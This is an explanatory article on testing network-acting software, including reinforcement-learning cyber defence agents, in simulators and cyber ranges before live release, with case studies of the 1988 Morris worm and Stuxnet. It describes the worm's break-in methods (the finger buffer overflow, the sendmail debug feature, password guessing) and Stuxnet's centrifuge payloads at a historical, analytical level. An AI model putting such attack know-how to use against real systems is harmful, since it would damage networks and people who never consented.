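# Releasing cyber software onto live networks after testing it only in simulation

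## Simulators, test networks and why software behaves differently on live ones

Some software acts on computer networks without a person directing each step. A worm copies itself from machine to machine, a security product updates itself on every computer that runs it, and a defence program cuts off a machine it has classed as compromised. Newer programs called AI agents choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, and some of them attack or defend networks.

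Developers usually test such software in an artificial environment first. A live network is in use and has real users, data and owners, so a mistake there affects people who never agreed to an experiment. Caution is most clearly needed with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards for good outcomes, because the agent must make errors to learn. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026), a paper on moving attack agents from one environment to another, treats training directly on an organisation's working systems as unsafe.

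Software that did well in a simulator or test network may behave differently on a live network. Engineers call this difference the sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics and self-driving cars. *Navigating Challenges and Opportunities in the Cyber Domain With Sim2real Techniques* (Nack and Bastian, 2024) found that methods for closing the gap were still largely unexplored in cybersecurity. The problem is older than the term and goes back at least to the Morris worm of 1988.

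### From simulator to live network

A simulator is a program that computes how a network would respond, without running the network's real software. It represents hosts, connections and attackers as entries in a data structure, and the modeller decides how much detail each entry contains. Yawning Titan, a simulator for trying out learning algorithms, includes very little. According to *The Road Towards Autonomous Cybersecurity Agents*, by Drašar, Ruman and colleagues, it records little about a host beyond whether an attacker controls it. Leaving out detail makes a simulator faster, which matters because reinforcement learning needs so many attempts that Drašar and colleagues think it infeasible on real networks, or on virtual ones of reasonable complexity. Figures in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, by Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026),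 support this view. They trained defence agents on 2 million simulated steps, which would have taken nearly two years of continuous running on their test network, where an agent could act once every 30 seconds. A failed trial in a simulator also harms nobody and requires only a restart.

An emulated network is a replica that runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines, which imitate physical hardware. *Lessons Learned from 10k Experiments to Compare Virtual and Physical Testbeds*, by Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, measures how much the imitation matters. The researchers had a web client request fixed pages from a server more than 10,000 times, on physical and virtual machines. In a talk on the comparison, Crussell (2019) said the virtual machines came within 10% of the physical ones. However, although virtualisation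 adds delay, in short bursts a virtual machine can receive data faster than the underlying network carries it. With one network card driver, a few runs also stalled, typically for 13 seconds, while the driver locked up and reset.

A 13-second stall can matter to one program and not to another. Fidelity is how closely a test environment matches the live network in the respects that matter to the software being tested, so the same emulated network can have high fidelity for a program that fetches web pages and low fidelity for one that gives up after ten seconds of silence. Emulation is also slow because it runs real software in real time. Nyberg and colleagues looked for earlier studies that had both trained and tested learning defenders on realistic networks, and all the studies they found used fewer than ten hosts.

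A cyber range is an emulated network built for attack and defence exercises or for testing AI agents. It includes people, or programs that stand in for them, as well as machines. Nyberg and colleagues used Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's range. Their network had 37 virtual machines, programs that exchanged emails and opened files on a schedule, and an automated attacker named Lore. Each trial took two hours, after half an hour for the restored network to settle, so their 134 trials come to about two weeks of running time even if nothing goes wrong. A technical mishap once wiped the entire network, which would be catastrophic on a live one, but the team restored it from saved snapshots and put back the later additions by hand.

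Much published testing stops at the simulator because going further takes so much work. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, tested its agents only in simulation. It acknowledged that these tests could not fully determine how the agents would perform on the target network, but explained that a proper evaluation on the emulated network was a major piece of work in itself.

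After testing on the range, the developer can use a staged rollout on a live network, releasing the software to a small share of machines or users first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. The machines, users and traffic are all real, so nobody has to model them. The first machines may still differ from the others, and some faults may appear only when the software runs everywhere. Each stage adds waiting time, because faults take time to appear and somebody has to watch for them. The software can do real damage, but the size of the first group limits that damage unless the software spreads by itself.

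When software runs on the whole live network, nothing is left to model, and testing it is the same as using it. Software can reach this stage before its designers intend it to. Floyd and Paxson (2001), in *Difficulties in Simulating the Internet*, use the phrase "success disaster" for a new function that is released before it is finished and spreads because people find it useful. Their example is HTTP, the protocol of the World Wide Web, which its designers might have improved significantly if they had foreseen that the whole Internet would use it.

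### The parts of the sim-to-real gap

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists, divides the gap between simulation and live networks in two. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the live network and its copy, both in the network and hosts and in the users and attackers. The modelling gap is the difference between that copy and the task the agent receives, and has four parts: sequence, observation, action and reward.

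The division matters in practice because a better replica narrows only the virtualisation gap. An agent trained on a real production network, with real users and attackers, would have no virtualisation gap, but it could still be useless if its developers scored its actions badly.

Nyberg and colleagues published an appendix of their own mishaps, with small examples for most of the parts. In principle, a defender can delete a user account on a host once an attacker has captured it. But the account that Lore mostly captured was root, the administrator's account, and deleting root broke the machine, so the team had to drop the action. The simulated users could at first switch machines on, as office staff can, so they kept switching on the machines that the defence program had just shut down.

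Many simulators handle events in sequence, with the attacker moving first and then the defender. On a live network, events happen at the same time and messages can arrive late. The defence program on the Swedish range collected alerts every 30 seconds and occasionally received one about a machine it had already disabled. A program trained in a turn-based simulator has had no practice with such outdated alerts.

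A simulator holds the complete state of the network, so the observations it gives the agent can easily include a flag marking each host as "compromised" or "clean". Hicks and colleagues report that workshop participants called these "magic" observations, since no monitoring tool can supply them. A real defender has logs and alerts, some of which are false and some of which never arrive. In the MAL simulator, each step of an attack corresponded directly to something the defender observed. On the range, the team had to match log entries to attack steps by hand, and because of an error, one step, an attempt to connect to another part of the network, never matched any entry.

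In simulation, an order to shut down a machine can simply succeed. On the range, such orders sometimes failed because a message queue was full, and the software carried on as if they had worked. Orders also had side effects. The first version of the command to isolate a machine cut the connection that carried the machine's alerts, so the defence program received nothing more from the suspect machine.

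Making the replica more realistic does not fix flaws in the reward used to train an agent. Hicks and colleagues give a typical scoring scheme: minus 2 when an attacker compromises a host, minus 1 for restoring a host, and plus 0.1 for taking no action. Under this scheme, restoring an office laptop and restoring the payroll server both lose one point, although only restoring the server delays everyone's salary. An agent trained on these scores has no reason to take more care with the server. Nyberg and colleagues weighted each class of host from 1 to 5, using values from an outside party, but still cautioned that a single number may not capture what users and operators need.

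A test environment is often easier than a live network. An agent has an unfair advantage if it receives information it could not get on a live network, or if it never has to distinguish intruders from legitimate users. In an extreme case on the Swedish range, the attacker, Lore, malfunctioned and did nothing for a number of rounds, and the team credited its poor results to the defenders. They found the mistake only when they compared the results with those of a defender that took no action, which did very well.

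A test network can also be harder than a live one. Hicks and colleagues note that an observation from a virtual network may contain less information than a human operator would have. By an oversight, the machine through which Lore entered the Swedish range lacked the monitoring software it was supposed to run. The defenders could therefore never expel the attacker, as they could have done in the simulator, and the test was harder than its designers intended. An easy test is the greater danger for defence software, because it makes the software seem more effective than it is, but a hard test is the greater danger for a program that people fear could break into systems, because its failure may wrongly reassure them.

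One common remedy is to vary the simulation so that the agent cannot depend on any single set of details. Nack and Bastian call this domain randomisation, and *The MAL Simulator* applied it by leaving the agent uncertain about the shape and size of the network, the attacker's strategy and the point of entry. Hicks and colleagues add that developers should check a simulator's outputs against emulated or real machines. Both measures help, but they require somebody to know which details might differ, and *Crossing the Cyber Divide* assumes that the developer has only partial knowledge of the target network.

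### Why a large network resists modelling

A developer with more time and money could presumably learn more about the target. Floyd and Paxson, researchers who had spent years measuring and simulating Internet traffic, doubted that this would be enough for a very large network. Their reasons concern the network itself more than the modeller's skill.

One reason software behaves differently on live networks is the variety of machines and links. The Internet Protocol hides this variety by allowing any machine to connect to any other. In 2001 the slowest links moved a few hundred bytes a second, and the fastest were millions of times quicker. TCP, the rules most computers use to exchange data reliably, existed in more than 400 distinguishable implementations and versions, each with its own quirks. Roughly 100 million computers were then connected, so a quirk found in only a tiny fraction of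 them still affected thousands of machines, and events too rare to appear in a laboratory happened routinely somewhere on the network.

The network also keeps changing, even in respects that look stable, so a simulator tuned to past measurements can soon become inaccurate. At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, the median size of a file transfer in October 1992 was 4,500 bytes. Five months later it was 2,100 bytes, even though a few extreme values barely affect a median and the first figure was based on some 60,000 transfers. Between March 1998 and late 2000, the median went from 10,900 bytes to 5,600, back to 10,900, up to 62,000 and down again to about 10,000.

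Replaying recorded traffic in a simulator to make it realistic leaves out the feedback between the network and the senders. Computers that send data over the Internet slow down when they detect congestion, so the timing of every packet in a recording reflects the state of the network at the time. If a researcher replays the recording on a simulated network with a faster link, or with new software in the middle, the packets still leave at the old pace, although real senders would have reacted to the change. The simulation then produces wrong results that look plausible, and no error message appears.

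Floyd and Paxson propose recording what the senders were trying to do, such as fetching a file of a certain size, and letting the simulated network determine the timing. Even this fails when people or applications also adapt to the network. A video service may lower its picture quality on a slow connection, and a frustrated user may log off. Security software has a simpler version of the same problem. The Swedish group's interface can run on saved logs, but the group notes that a defender's actions then have no effect. The recorded attack continues unchanged even if the defender has "shut down" the machine it came from.

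Less of this applies to a company network of a few dozen machines than to the Internet, because a company can make an inventory of its own computers. Floyd and Paxson also accept that a simulator may settle a well-defined question, such as which of two designs performs better in one specified environment. They object to researchers taking simulated numbers at face value, and they conclude that no single set of scenarios can show that a system will perform well on the Internet of the future. They recommend running a range of scenarios and building on the few regularities that hold almost everywhere, such as the dip in traffic at lunchtime. Feedback can still occur in a small network, as it did when the simulated staff turned their machines back on in a network of 37.

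### What a run of clean tests allows

Suppose now that the software passes every test. How much has the developer learned?

If runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p for small p, that value is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications, and gave it for n above 30.

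After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. If the true rate were any higher, 300 clean runs in a row would occur less than one time in twenty. This does not show that the rate is zero. Nyberg and colleagues ran about 30 trials for each type of agent, so even a perfect score would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

A failure rate of 1% can be intolerable when software runs on a great many machines. Even a fault that occurs in one run in 10,000 has about a 97% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰) of not appearing in 300 test runs. But if 100,000 machines each run the software once, the developer should expect ten failures, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 10,000 would take some 30,000 clean runs. At two and a half hours a run, that would take more than eight years on a single range like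 the Swedish one.

Ten failures is also only an average. The average is a good guide if each machine fails for its own reasons, but if the fault depends on something all the machines share, they may all fail together or not at all.

The bound holds only if testers sample their runs from the conditions in which the software will be used. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, states the formal requirement as independent events with a constant probability, and test networks can violate it without anyone noticing. A cyber range restores the same snapshot before every trial. At Sandia, most measurements barely varied between repetitions, and Crussell and colleagues suggested that work like theirs might not need so many. A developer whose 300 runs are nearly identical has in effect run one test, so the sample size in the formula is not 300. Repeating the same test will never reveal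 some faults, such as the one in the CrowdStrike update of July 2024.

Even when test runs vary, they may all take place under the wrong conditions. Nyberg and colleagues measured how often their monitoring rules raised a false alert when no attacker was present. For each type of attack step, the average chance of a false alert in any 30-second interval was 1.7% on a network without simulated users and 3.3% with them. More runs without simulated users would have made the lower figure more precise, but would not have revealed the higher one. The Sandia team had a similar problem with minimega, the program that set up their virtual machines. A rare bug in its packet-recording function never caused a crash while they made a few long recordings, but it surfaced when they began making thousands of short ones.

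A clean test record also depends on someone noticing the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises people who read that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed and for how long. A defence program that silently fails to carry out its orders can pass any number of tests if nobody checks whether the machines switched off.

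Staged rollout avoids part of this difficulty because the first machines to receive the software are already in use, but a small first stage can still miss rare faults. If a developer with 100,000 machines releases to 1% of them, and each runs the software once, a one-in-10,000 fault has about a 90% chance of staying hidden. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer would have to include some 30,000 machines in the first stage, chosen to resemble the rest.

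## The Morris worm, released in 1988 without a trial

A developer cannot release a worm to 1% of machines first, because each copy finds its own next targets. The developer has to get the rate of spread right before the first copy runs. Robert Tappan Morris, a computer science graduate student at Cornell University, misjudged that rate, and the worm he released on 2 November 1988 overloaded computers across the United States within hours.

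Nothing in the program suggests that Morris wanted to break those computers. Programmers at several universities captured copies of the worm and reconstructed its source code. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* reports that it deleted no files except its own, left nothing behind to do harm later and sent no guessed passwords back to its author. According to a friend, Morris wrote the worm simply to see if it could be done. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Program* (1988) infers from the code that the worm was meant to infect as many machines as possible and to be hard to trace and stop. The second aim depended on the machines working normally, because a very slow machine attracts attention.

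The worm ran on two kinds of computer, the VAX and the Sun-3, under versions of the Berkeley Unix operating system. It could enter through finger, a service that reports who uses a machine. The finger server set aside 512 bytes for each request but didn't check the request's length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the surplus overwrote the address to which the server would return when it finished, so the server ran the worm's instructions instead. The worm could also enter through a debugging feature of the mail program sendmail, which let a stranger send commands in place of a recipient's name. It also guessed passwords, starting with variations on each user's name and a list of 432 words, and exploited machines that accepted logins from one another without a password.

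### The evening of 2 November

Morris tested one part of the worm, the sendmail attack. The mail logs at Cornell show trials of it from 19 October, according to *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an account from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Nothing suggests that he tried the whole program on a closed network. Spafford thought the code looked untested or prematurely released, though he conceded that anything beyond testing the parts separately would have been difficult. A few attempts against one target can show whether a break-in works, but not how many copies will accumulate, because that depends on all the machines together.

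Accounts of the launch differ. According to Cornell's logs, the worm started there at 5:02 pm Eastern time, either as a test or as the actual release, and infected a second Cornell machine two minutes later. Paul Graham of Harvard told the *New York Times* that it started on a machine at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, through a remote login from Cornell. Worm files on a machine at the laboratory had timestamps of about 9 pm Eastern. By 9:24 pm the worm had reached the RAND Corporation in California.

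According to Seeley's log from Utah, the worm infected the computer science department's main machine, a VAX 8600, at 8:49 pm Pacific time. The machine's load, which Unix measures as the average number of jobs ready to run, was typically between 0.5 and 2 at that hour. It reached 5 after 32 minutes and 16 after 72. Five minutes later the machine hit its limit of 100 runnable processes, and nobody could use it. Jeff Forys, who worked there, killed the worms at 10:20 pm, but new ones arrived over the network and drove the load to 27 within 21 minutes. He shut the machine down. Half an hour later it was running again, with a load of 37 even though he was still killing worms as they appeared.

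Morris had no way to recall the program. Just after half past midnight Pacific time, Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted an anonymous warning on Morris's behalf, with an apology and instructions for blocking the worm. Operators had shut down a gateway on the message's route to contain the worm, so the warning arrived almost two days late.

### The one-in-seven rule

The worm had a safeguard against overload. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court decision that upheld Morris's conviction, the worm checked whether a machine already had a copy and skipped it if the answer was "yes". Morris expected administrators to defend their machines by faking a "yes", so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer. The worm also vanished when a machine shut down, which should have cleared any accumulated copies. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*,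 drawing on court documents, gives the same one-in-seven rule.

The reconstructed code works in a different order. The worm installs and starts a new copy on the target machine without any check. The new copy first tries to infect at least one other machine, and only then looks for an older copy on its own. With a probability of one in seven it skips even this check, and Spafford and Seeley call such copies immortal because they never again take part in the thinning. Otherwise the two copies exchange random numbers, and the result marks one of them to exit, with even odds. (Seeley and Spafford disagree about which result marks which copy, but this makes no difference to the numbers.)

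According to the court, six in seven infected machines would not receive a second copy. But in the code, every successful attack on an infected machine starts another program there, which the machine must first build.

A copy marked to exit also does not exit at once. It has to finish its current round of attacks and try more than ten words from its list as passwords. Seeley calculated that a new copy marked to exit runs for at least 15.5 minutes and attacks at least eight hosts in that time. Its successors do not inherit a record of which machines already have the worm, so they attack the same machines again, including the one their parent came from.

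Eichin and Rochlis considered timing more important. If several copies reached a clean machine within 5 to 20 seconds of one another, each checked for an older copy, found none, and tried to become the copy that listens for newcomers. One succeeded, and the others became immune to later checks. The exchange of numbers between copies could also exceed its time limit on a slow machine, and the copy that timed out then ran indefinitely, so overload produced more permanent copies, which added to the overload.

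The investigators could only guess why the author had chosen one in seven. Spafford guessed that it was a defence against fake worms, which matches the court's account. Seeley suggested that it was a precaution against an older copy that had stopped responding. He also thought the controls might be deliberately weak, as a compromise between spreading fast and staying hidden. Spafford argued that an indifferent author would not have limited the program's growth at all, so this one must have misunderstood how it would spread. The court attributed the failure to Morris underestimating how often reinfection would occur, which supports Spafford's view.

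### Growth after every machine is infected

A simple model shows why that estimate mattered so much. Suppose that each copy makes b attempts an hour on vulnerable machines. While nearly all the machines are clean, nearly every attempt succeeds, and the number of copies grows at a rate of b an hour. It might seem that growth must stop when no clean machines remain. But even on the court's version of the rule, one attempt in seven still adds a copy. If c is the average number of copies per machine, then

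dc/dt = (b/7) × c,

and a network that starts with one copy on each machine has c = e^(bt/7) copies per machine after t hours.

Nobody measured b, so any value is only illustrative. If b is 7, the growth rate is 1 an hour, copies double about every 42 minutes, and after six hours each machine has e⁶, or roughly 400, copies. The formula omits slowdown and exits, and no machine like Utah's could have run so many. As a rough check, eight attacks in 15.5 minutes is about 31 an hour, so a b of 7 means that a little under a quarter of the attacks reach vulnerable machines.

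If Morris had chosen odds of one in 700 instead, the growth rate would have been 0.01 an hour, and six hours would have added only about 6% to the number of copies. Administrators might have noticed nothing that night. But the growth would still have been exponential, and a machine that nobody restarted would have had about five copies after a week and 29 after two. Longer odds only delay the overload unless copies also exit at least as fast as new ones arrive.

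The model leaves out the marked copies, which continue to attack until they exit. Of every seven successful attacks on infected machines, on average one adds an immortal copy, three add a new copy that is marked to exit, and three add a new copy that replaces an old one. With the same b of 7, if the old copies exit at once and the marked new copies run for 15.5 minutes, the number of running copies doubles about every 20 minutes rather than every 42. At Utah the load rose from 5 to 16 in 40 minutes, doubling about every 24 minutes. The match may be partly luck, because b is an assumption and the load figure counts every kind of job. But with the same b, the court's simpler rule gives slower growth than Utah recorded.

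### Would a simulator have helped?

Michael Rabin, a computer scientist whose emphasis on randomisation reportedly inspired the one-in-seven rule, is supposed to have said that Morris "should have tried it on a simulator first". The remark is usually sourced to a handbook on Metasploit, a toolkit for breaking into computers, which is weak evidence for his exact words because it was published about two decades after the worm. The advice is worth testing regardless of who gave it.

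A simulator would have shown Morris that copies go on multiplying after every machine is infected. Whether this would have alarmed him depends on the attempt rate he entered. If he had assumed that each copy would make one attempt a day, the simulator would have shown an average of 2.7 copies per machine after a week. If machines restart about once a week, the restarts would clear the extra copies, and the design would look safe. At seven attempts an hour, the simulator would have shown 400 copies per machine by the end of the evening. Both results would be correct for the rate entered, but Morris misjudged that rate.

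Morris could have worked out part of it from his own program. Seeley calculated eight attacks in 15.5 minutes by reading the code and adding up its waiting times. Morris could have done the same, or run one copy against a list of dummy addresses and counted. Either method would have shown him that a copy attacks a new host every two minutes or so, which would have made one attempt a day look implausible.

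The other part is the share of attacks that reach a vulnerable machine. For the worm, this depended on how thousands of strangers had set up their computers. Spafford gives several examples. The finger attack worked on VAX machines but only crashed the server on a Sun. Sites with heavy mail traffic often processed incoming mail every 30 to 90 minutes, but the attacking copy waited only two minutes for its program to connect back, so the mail attack usually failed there. Ohio State University escaped because all its known machines were types the worm could not infect.

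A single value of b may also not fit the whole network. With b at 7 and targets chosen at random, one copy would reach 2,000 clean machines in about 65 minutes. Yet Utah's main machine was still clean almost three hours after the timestamp on the files at MIT. The worm attacked gateways first and then machines named in its host's files, so copies probably accumulated among neighbouring machines before they reached more distant ones. A simulator that picked targets at random would have made the worm spread too fast across the country and too slowly within a department.

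Morris might have learned more from a few spare computers disconnected from everything else. Each copy of the worm recorded which machines it had infected and left them alone for 12 hours, so on a closed network of five machines it had only four targets. Under the court's version of the rule, those four attempts add an average of 4/7 of a copy. Because this is less than one, the number of copies levels off at about two per machine until the 12 hours are up. That result from a five-machine simulator built on the rule would have reassured him. In the actual program, however, every successful attack starts a running copy, and even a copy marked to exit lasts long enough to attack all four of its targets. Five real machines would probably have filled with copies within the evening. Testing on them would also have exposed the timing faults, which a simulator includes only if its author already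 knows about them.

Between 1979 and 1981, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory experimented with worms meant to do useful work across many machines. These worms did not break into anything, but Spafford notes that some "did 'get away' during the tests". A trial of Morris's worm would have needed physically separate machines. Such trials were possible, and the makers of Stuxnet later tested their own self-spreading software on copies of its target. But a test on five machines could not have shown Morris how the worm would affect the Internet as a whole. Seeley reports that the worm ran some computers so close to capacity that they crashed from bugs that never appear under normal loads, and that copies in transit used up much of the capacity of the gateways between networks.

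### The damage and the court case

Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000. Graham, who says he was there when that figure originated, recalls someone guessing that the Internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected a tenth of them. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) also gives a total of more than 60,000 computers, but the tenth was not based on any measurement. Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator who helped to fight the worm, surveyed the network and counted about 2,000 infected machines within fifteen hours. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) puts the proportion at one computer in 20 or more, which would be at least 3,000 machines. According to a message from Stanford, the worm had reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that was right, Stanford alone accounted for more than half of Stoll's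 total.

Estimates of the cost are just as uncertain. The appeals court put the cost of dealing with the worm at $200 to $53,000 for each affected installation. Stoll estimated the total for the whole incident at $100,000 to $10 million. Most of the cost was people's time, as administrators worked through the night, restarted machines and disconnected networks. Seeley reports that one institution wiped every disk that had been online because its managers were frightened.

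The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applied to anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and so prevented others from using them, at a loss of $1,000 or more. Part of Morris's defence in *United States v. Morris* was that he had not intended the harm, and that the government had to prove he intended it as well as the access. The court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. In 1986 Congress had replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in a related part of the Act to protect people who entered a computer by mistake. The court found no sign that Congress also meant to excuse people who broke in deliberately and did damage by accident.

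Morris also argued that he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, so he had only exceeded his permission to use computers on the network. The court answered that he had used sendmail and finger for something other than their intended purpose, and that a program that guesses passwords plainly enters machines without authorisation. It upheld his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. An author who released a worm on purpose was therefore liable for the overload even if he had not expected it.

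A worm written with good intentions can still overload networks. In August 2003 an unknown author released Welchia, apparently as a public service. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as Blaster, another worm then spreading, removed Blaster, and tried to download and install Microsoft's patch. A patched machine no longer admitted new copies by that route, so Welchia should largely have avoided the reinfection that ruined Morris's design. But each copy searched for more machines by sending pings, short messages that request a reply, to long runs of addresses, and the combined traffic disrupted the networks that the worm was supposed to protect. The author had programmed Welchia to delete itself in 2004, which limited how long the traffic could last but did not reduce it in August.

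## Stuxnet, rehearsed on copies of its target

Stuxnet, a worm that attacked uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, is the best-known cyber tool reported to have been tested on physical copies of its target. The attack was reportedly carried out on behalf of the United States and Israel, and VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, found the worm in June 2010. Stuxnet's makers are said to have run it against working centrifuges of the type Iran used, whereas Morris had tried only one of his worm's methods of attack before he released it.

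### The payload and its target

Iran's centrifuges enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas in tall, thin rotors at about 63,000 revolutions a minute. Natanz ran them in groups of 164, called cascades. Industrial controllers, small computers with no screen or keyboard, set the speed of the motors and opened and closed the valves. Engineers programmed the controllers from ordinary Windows computers.

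Stuxnet therefore needed one part to spread from computer to computer until it reached one that programmed the right controllers, and another part, the payload, to damage the centrifuges.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two Stuxnet payloads. The earlier one raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The later one, in use from 2009, sped up the rotors by about a third for 15 minutes, then about a month later slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up to speed. Iran's rotors were fragile and often broke in ordinary use. Langner, a German security consultant who was among the first to decode the worm, thinks its makers wanted the rotors to wear out early so that Iran's engineers would doubt their own competence. Destroying hundreds of rotors at once would have given the attack away.

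Nobody outside Iran knows exactly how much damage the worm did. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakages would explain. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) puts the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010, after the worm had become public. The earlier date has better support, because international inspectors who visited in late 2009 found that Iran had taken 984 machines, exactly six cascades, out of service. A section of the worm's code also appears to address 984 machines. Langner cautions that the breakages could in theory have had another cause, since no information exists on how many controllers the worm infected.

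### The evidence for a rehearsal

Analysts could read the payload's commands to the motors in its code, but could not tell what would happen to the rotors. Albright and colleagues pointed out that 15 minutes might be too short for a centrifuge to reach the commanded top speed, and that a rotor might slow so gradually that it lost less than a fifth of its speed before the attack ended. They also did not know how the plant's own control system would respond. The worm's makers had to answer the same questions, and the surest way was to try the payload on real centrifuges.

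The first public report that Stuxnet's makers had tested it on copies of its target was *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011), published in the New York Times in January 2011. According to the article, Israel had tested the worm at Dimona, its nuclear complex in the Negev desert, on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. These were P-1 centrifuges, a type that the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had developed from a stolen Dutch design and sold to Iran and Libya. An anonymous American expert on nuclear intelligence said that the worm had been effective because "the Israelis tried it out". Avner Cohen, a historian of Israel's bomb programme, thought that knowledge of centrifuges had been critical, but he had no specific knowledge of Israel's part in the worm. American and Israeli officials refused to discuss Dimona.

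In June 2012, also in the New York Times, Sanger described tests in the United States. Libya had given up its P-1 centrifuges in 2003, and the Americans borrowed some of them for what officials called "destructive testing". They divided the work among several national laboratories so that even trusted staff would not understand the work's purpose. After several false starts, the worm made centrifuges destroy themselves. Towards the end of George W. Bush's presidency, the rubble of one lay on the conference table in the White House Situation Room. Sanger had spent 18 months interviewing current and former officials, none of whom let him use their names.

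These two reports are weaker evidence than they may seem. Sanger wrote one and co-wrote the other, so they may share some sources, and both rest largely on unnamed officials and experts. Langner thought the officials in the 2012 report seemed eager to take credit, which would give them a reason to describe the operation as carefully prepared. No government has published an account of the tests. In July 2026, Gupta's *How Stuxnet changed cyber warfare* still described the operation as "reportedly" carried out by the United States and Israel.

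Two technical analyses give the reports some indirect support. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, a study of the code by the American security company Symantec, speculates from the worm's features that its makers needed a copy of the target's controllers and attached equipment to test their work. Langner thought that they must have had a complete working cascade filled with real uranium gas, because changes in speed and pressure affect empty centrifuges differently. Neither argument depends on anonymous officials, but both show only that the makers needed a rehearsal, which doesn't prove that they carried one out.

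Langner's full cascade is also hard to reconcile with Sanger's "small-scale tests" on borrowed machines. Testing a single centrifuge can show that a rotor will break, but not how 164 connected centrifuges will react or what the plant's protection system will do when it starts to isolate the damaged ones. Dimona reportedly had rows of centrifuges, so tests there might have covered this, but Broad and colleagues do not report how many machines were used.

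The reports also don't cover every version. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that the oldest known version was in circulation by November 2007 and attacked valves. Sanger describes only tests of changes in centrifuge speed, so the valve attack may have been rehearsed separately without anyone reporting it, or not rehearsed at all. Even a perfect copy of the plant would have gone out of date, because Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade. Langner judged the valve attack so finely adjusted that almost any change in the plant's configuration would have defeated it.

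The makers also had little time to test one of the final builds. Symantec found that the June 2009 version infected its first computer about 12 hours after the makers compiled it (turned its source code into a finished program), if the computers' clocks were right. That would have been too short for a complete rehearsal of that build, because in the American tests the worm lay hidden for days or weeks before it acted. The makers may have rehearsed the same payload in an earlier build and changed something else just before release.

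### Infections outside Natanz

In July 2010 Symantec began monitoring the messages that infected computers sent to the makers' servers. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected machines, with internet addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60% of the machines were in Iran. In an early Symantec count, Indonesia was second with about 18% and India third with about 8%.

The monitoring missed every computer that could not reach those servers. From 22 August it recorded no new infections in Iran, most likely because Iran had blocked the connections. Threatpost's *Data Shows Iran No Longer A Stuxnet Hotspot* cites figures from Kaspersky, a Russian security company, that rank India first and Iran third. The ranking therefore depends on which machines a company can monitor, but both sets of figures include many infections far from Natanz.

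Every copy of the worm carried a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used the records in 3,280 samples to trace 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Gupta describes the five as suppliers whose staff travelled to and from Natanz. If that is right, the worm started outside the plant and did not have to escape from it to reach other companies. Its makers relied on contacts between companies to carry it into Natanz, and similar contacts could carry it anywhere else the suppliers did business.

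### Programming error or deliberate design

Officials told Sanger that a programming error had let the worm out. In their account, the worm copied itself onto an engineer's computer when he connected it to the centrifuges. When he later left Natanz and connected the computer to the internet, the worm did not detect that it was somewhere else and kept copying itself. One of the people briefing President Obama thought the Israelis had modified the code, and Vice President Biden also blamed them. Sanger found it unclear who had introduced the error.

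Langner argues that this cannot have happened as the officials described. An infected controller held only the payload, not the code that spreads the worm, so the worm could not have spread from a controller to an engineer's computer. He thinks the makers added new ways of spreading on purpose, probably because they could no longer get the program directly onto the right people's computers. The oldest version had spread only through project files for the controllers' engineering software. Later versions could also spread between Windows computers on the same network or on USB sticks.

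These later versions never tried random internet addresses, but a worm restricted to local networks could still cross continents, because contractors took their infected laptops to other clients and companies connected distant offices over the internet as if they were one local network. The infected machines also sent their names and addresses to the makers, and Langner infers that the makers expected the spread, accepted it and wanted to watch it. Symantec likewise suggested that the makers might have considered infections elsewhere a necessary side effect of reaching the target. The makers did set some limits. For example, a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers.

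An error would explain why the officials in Sanger's account were alarmed in the summer of 2010, but deliberate design better explains how and when the worm reached so many computers. The version released in March 2010 had more ways to spread than the June 2009 version and accounted for 69% of the infections Symantec traced. By then the makers had been able to collect reports from infected machines for about nine months, so the first version had in effect served as a small first stage.

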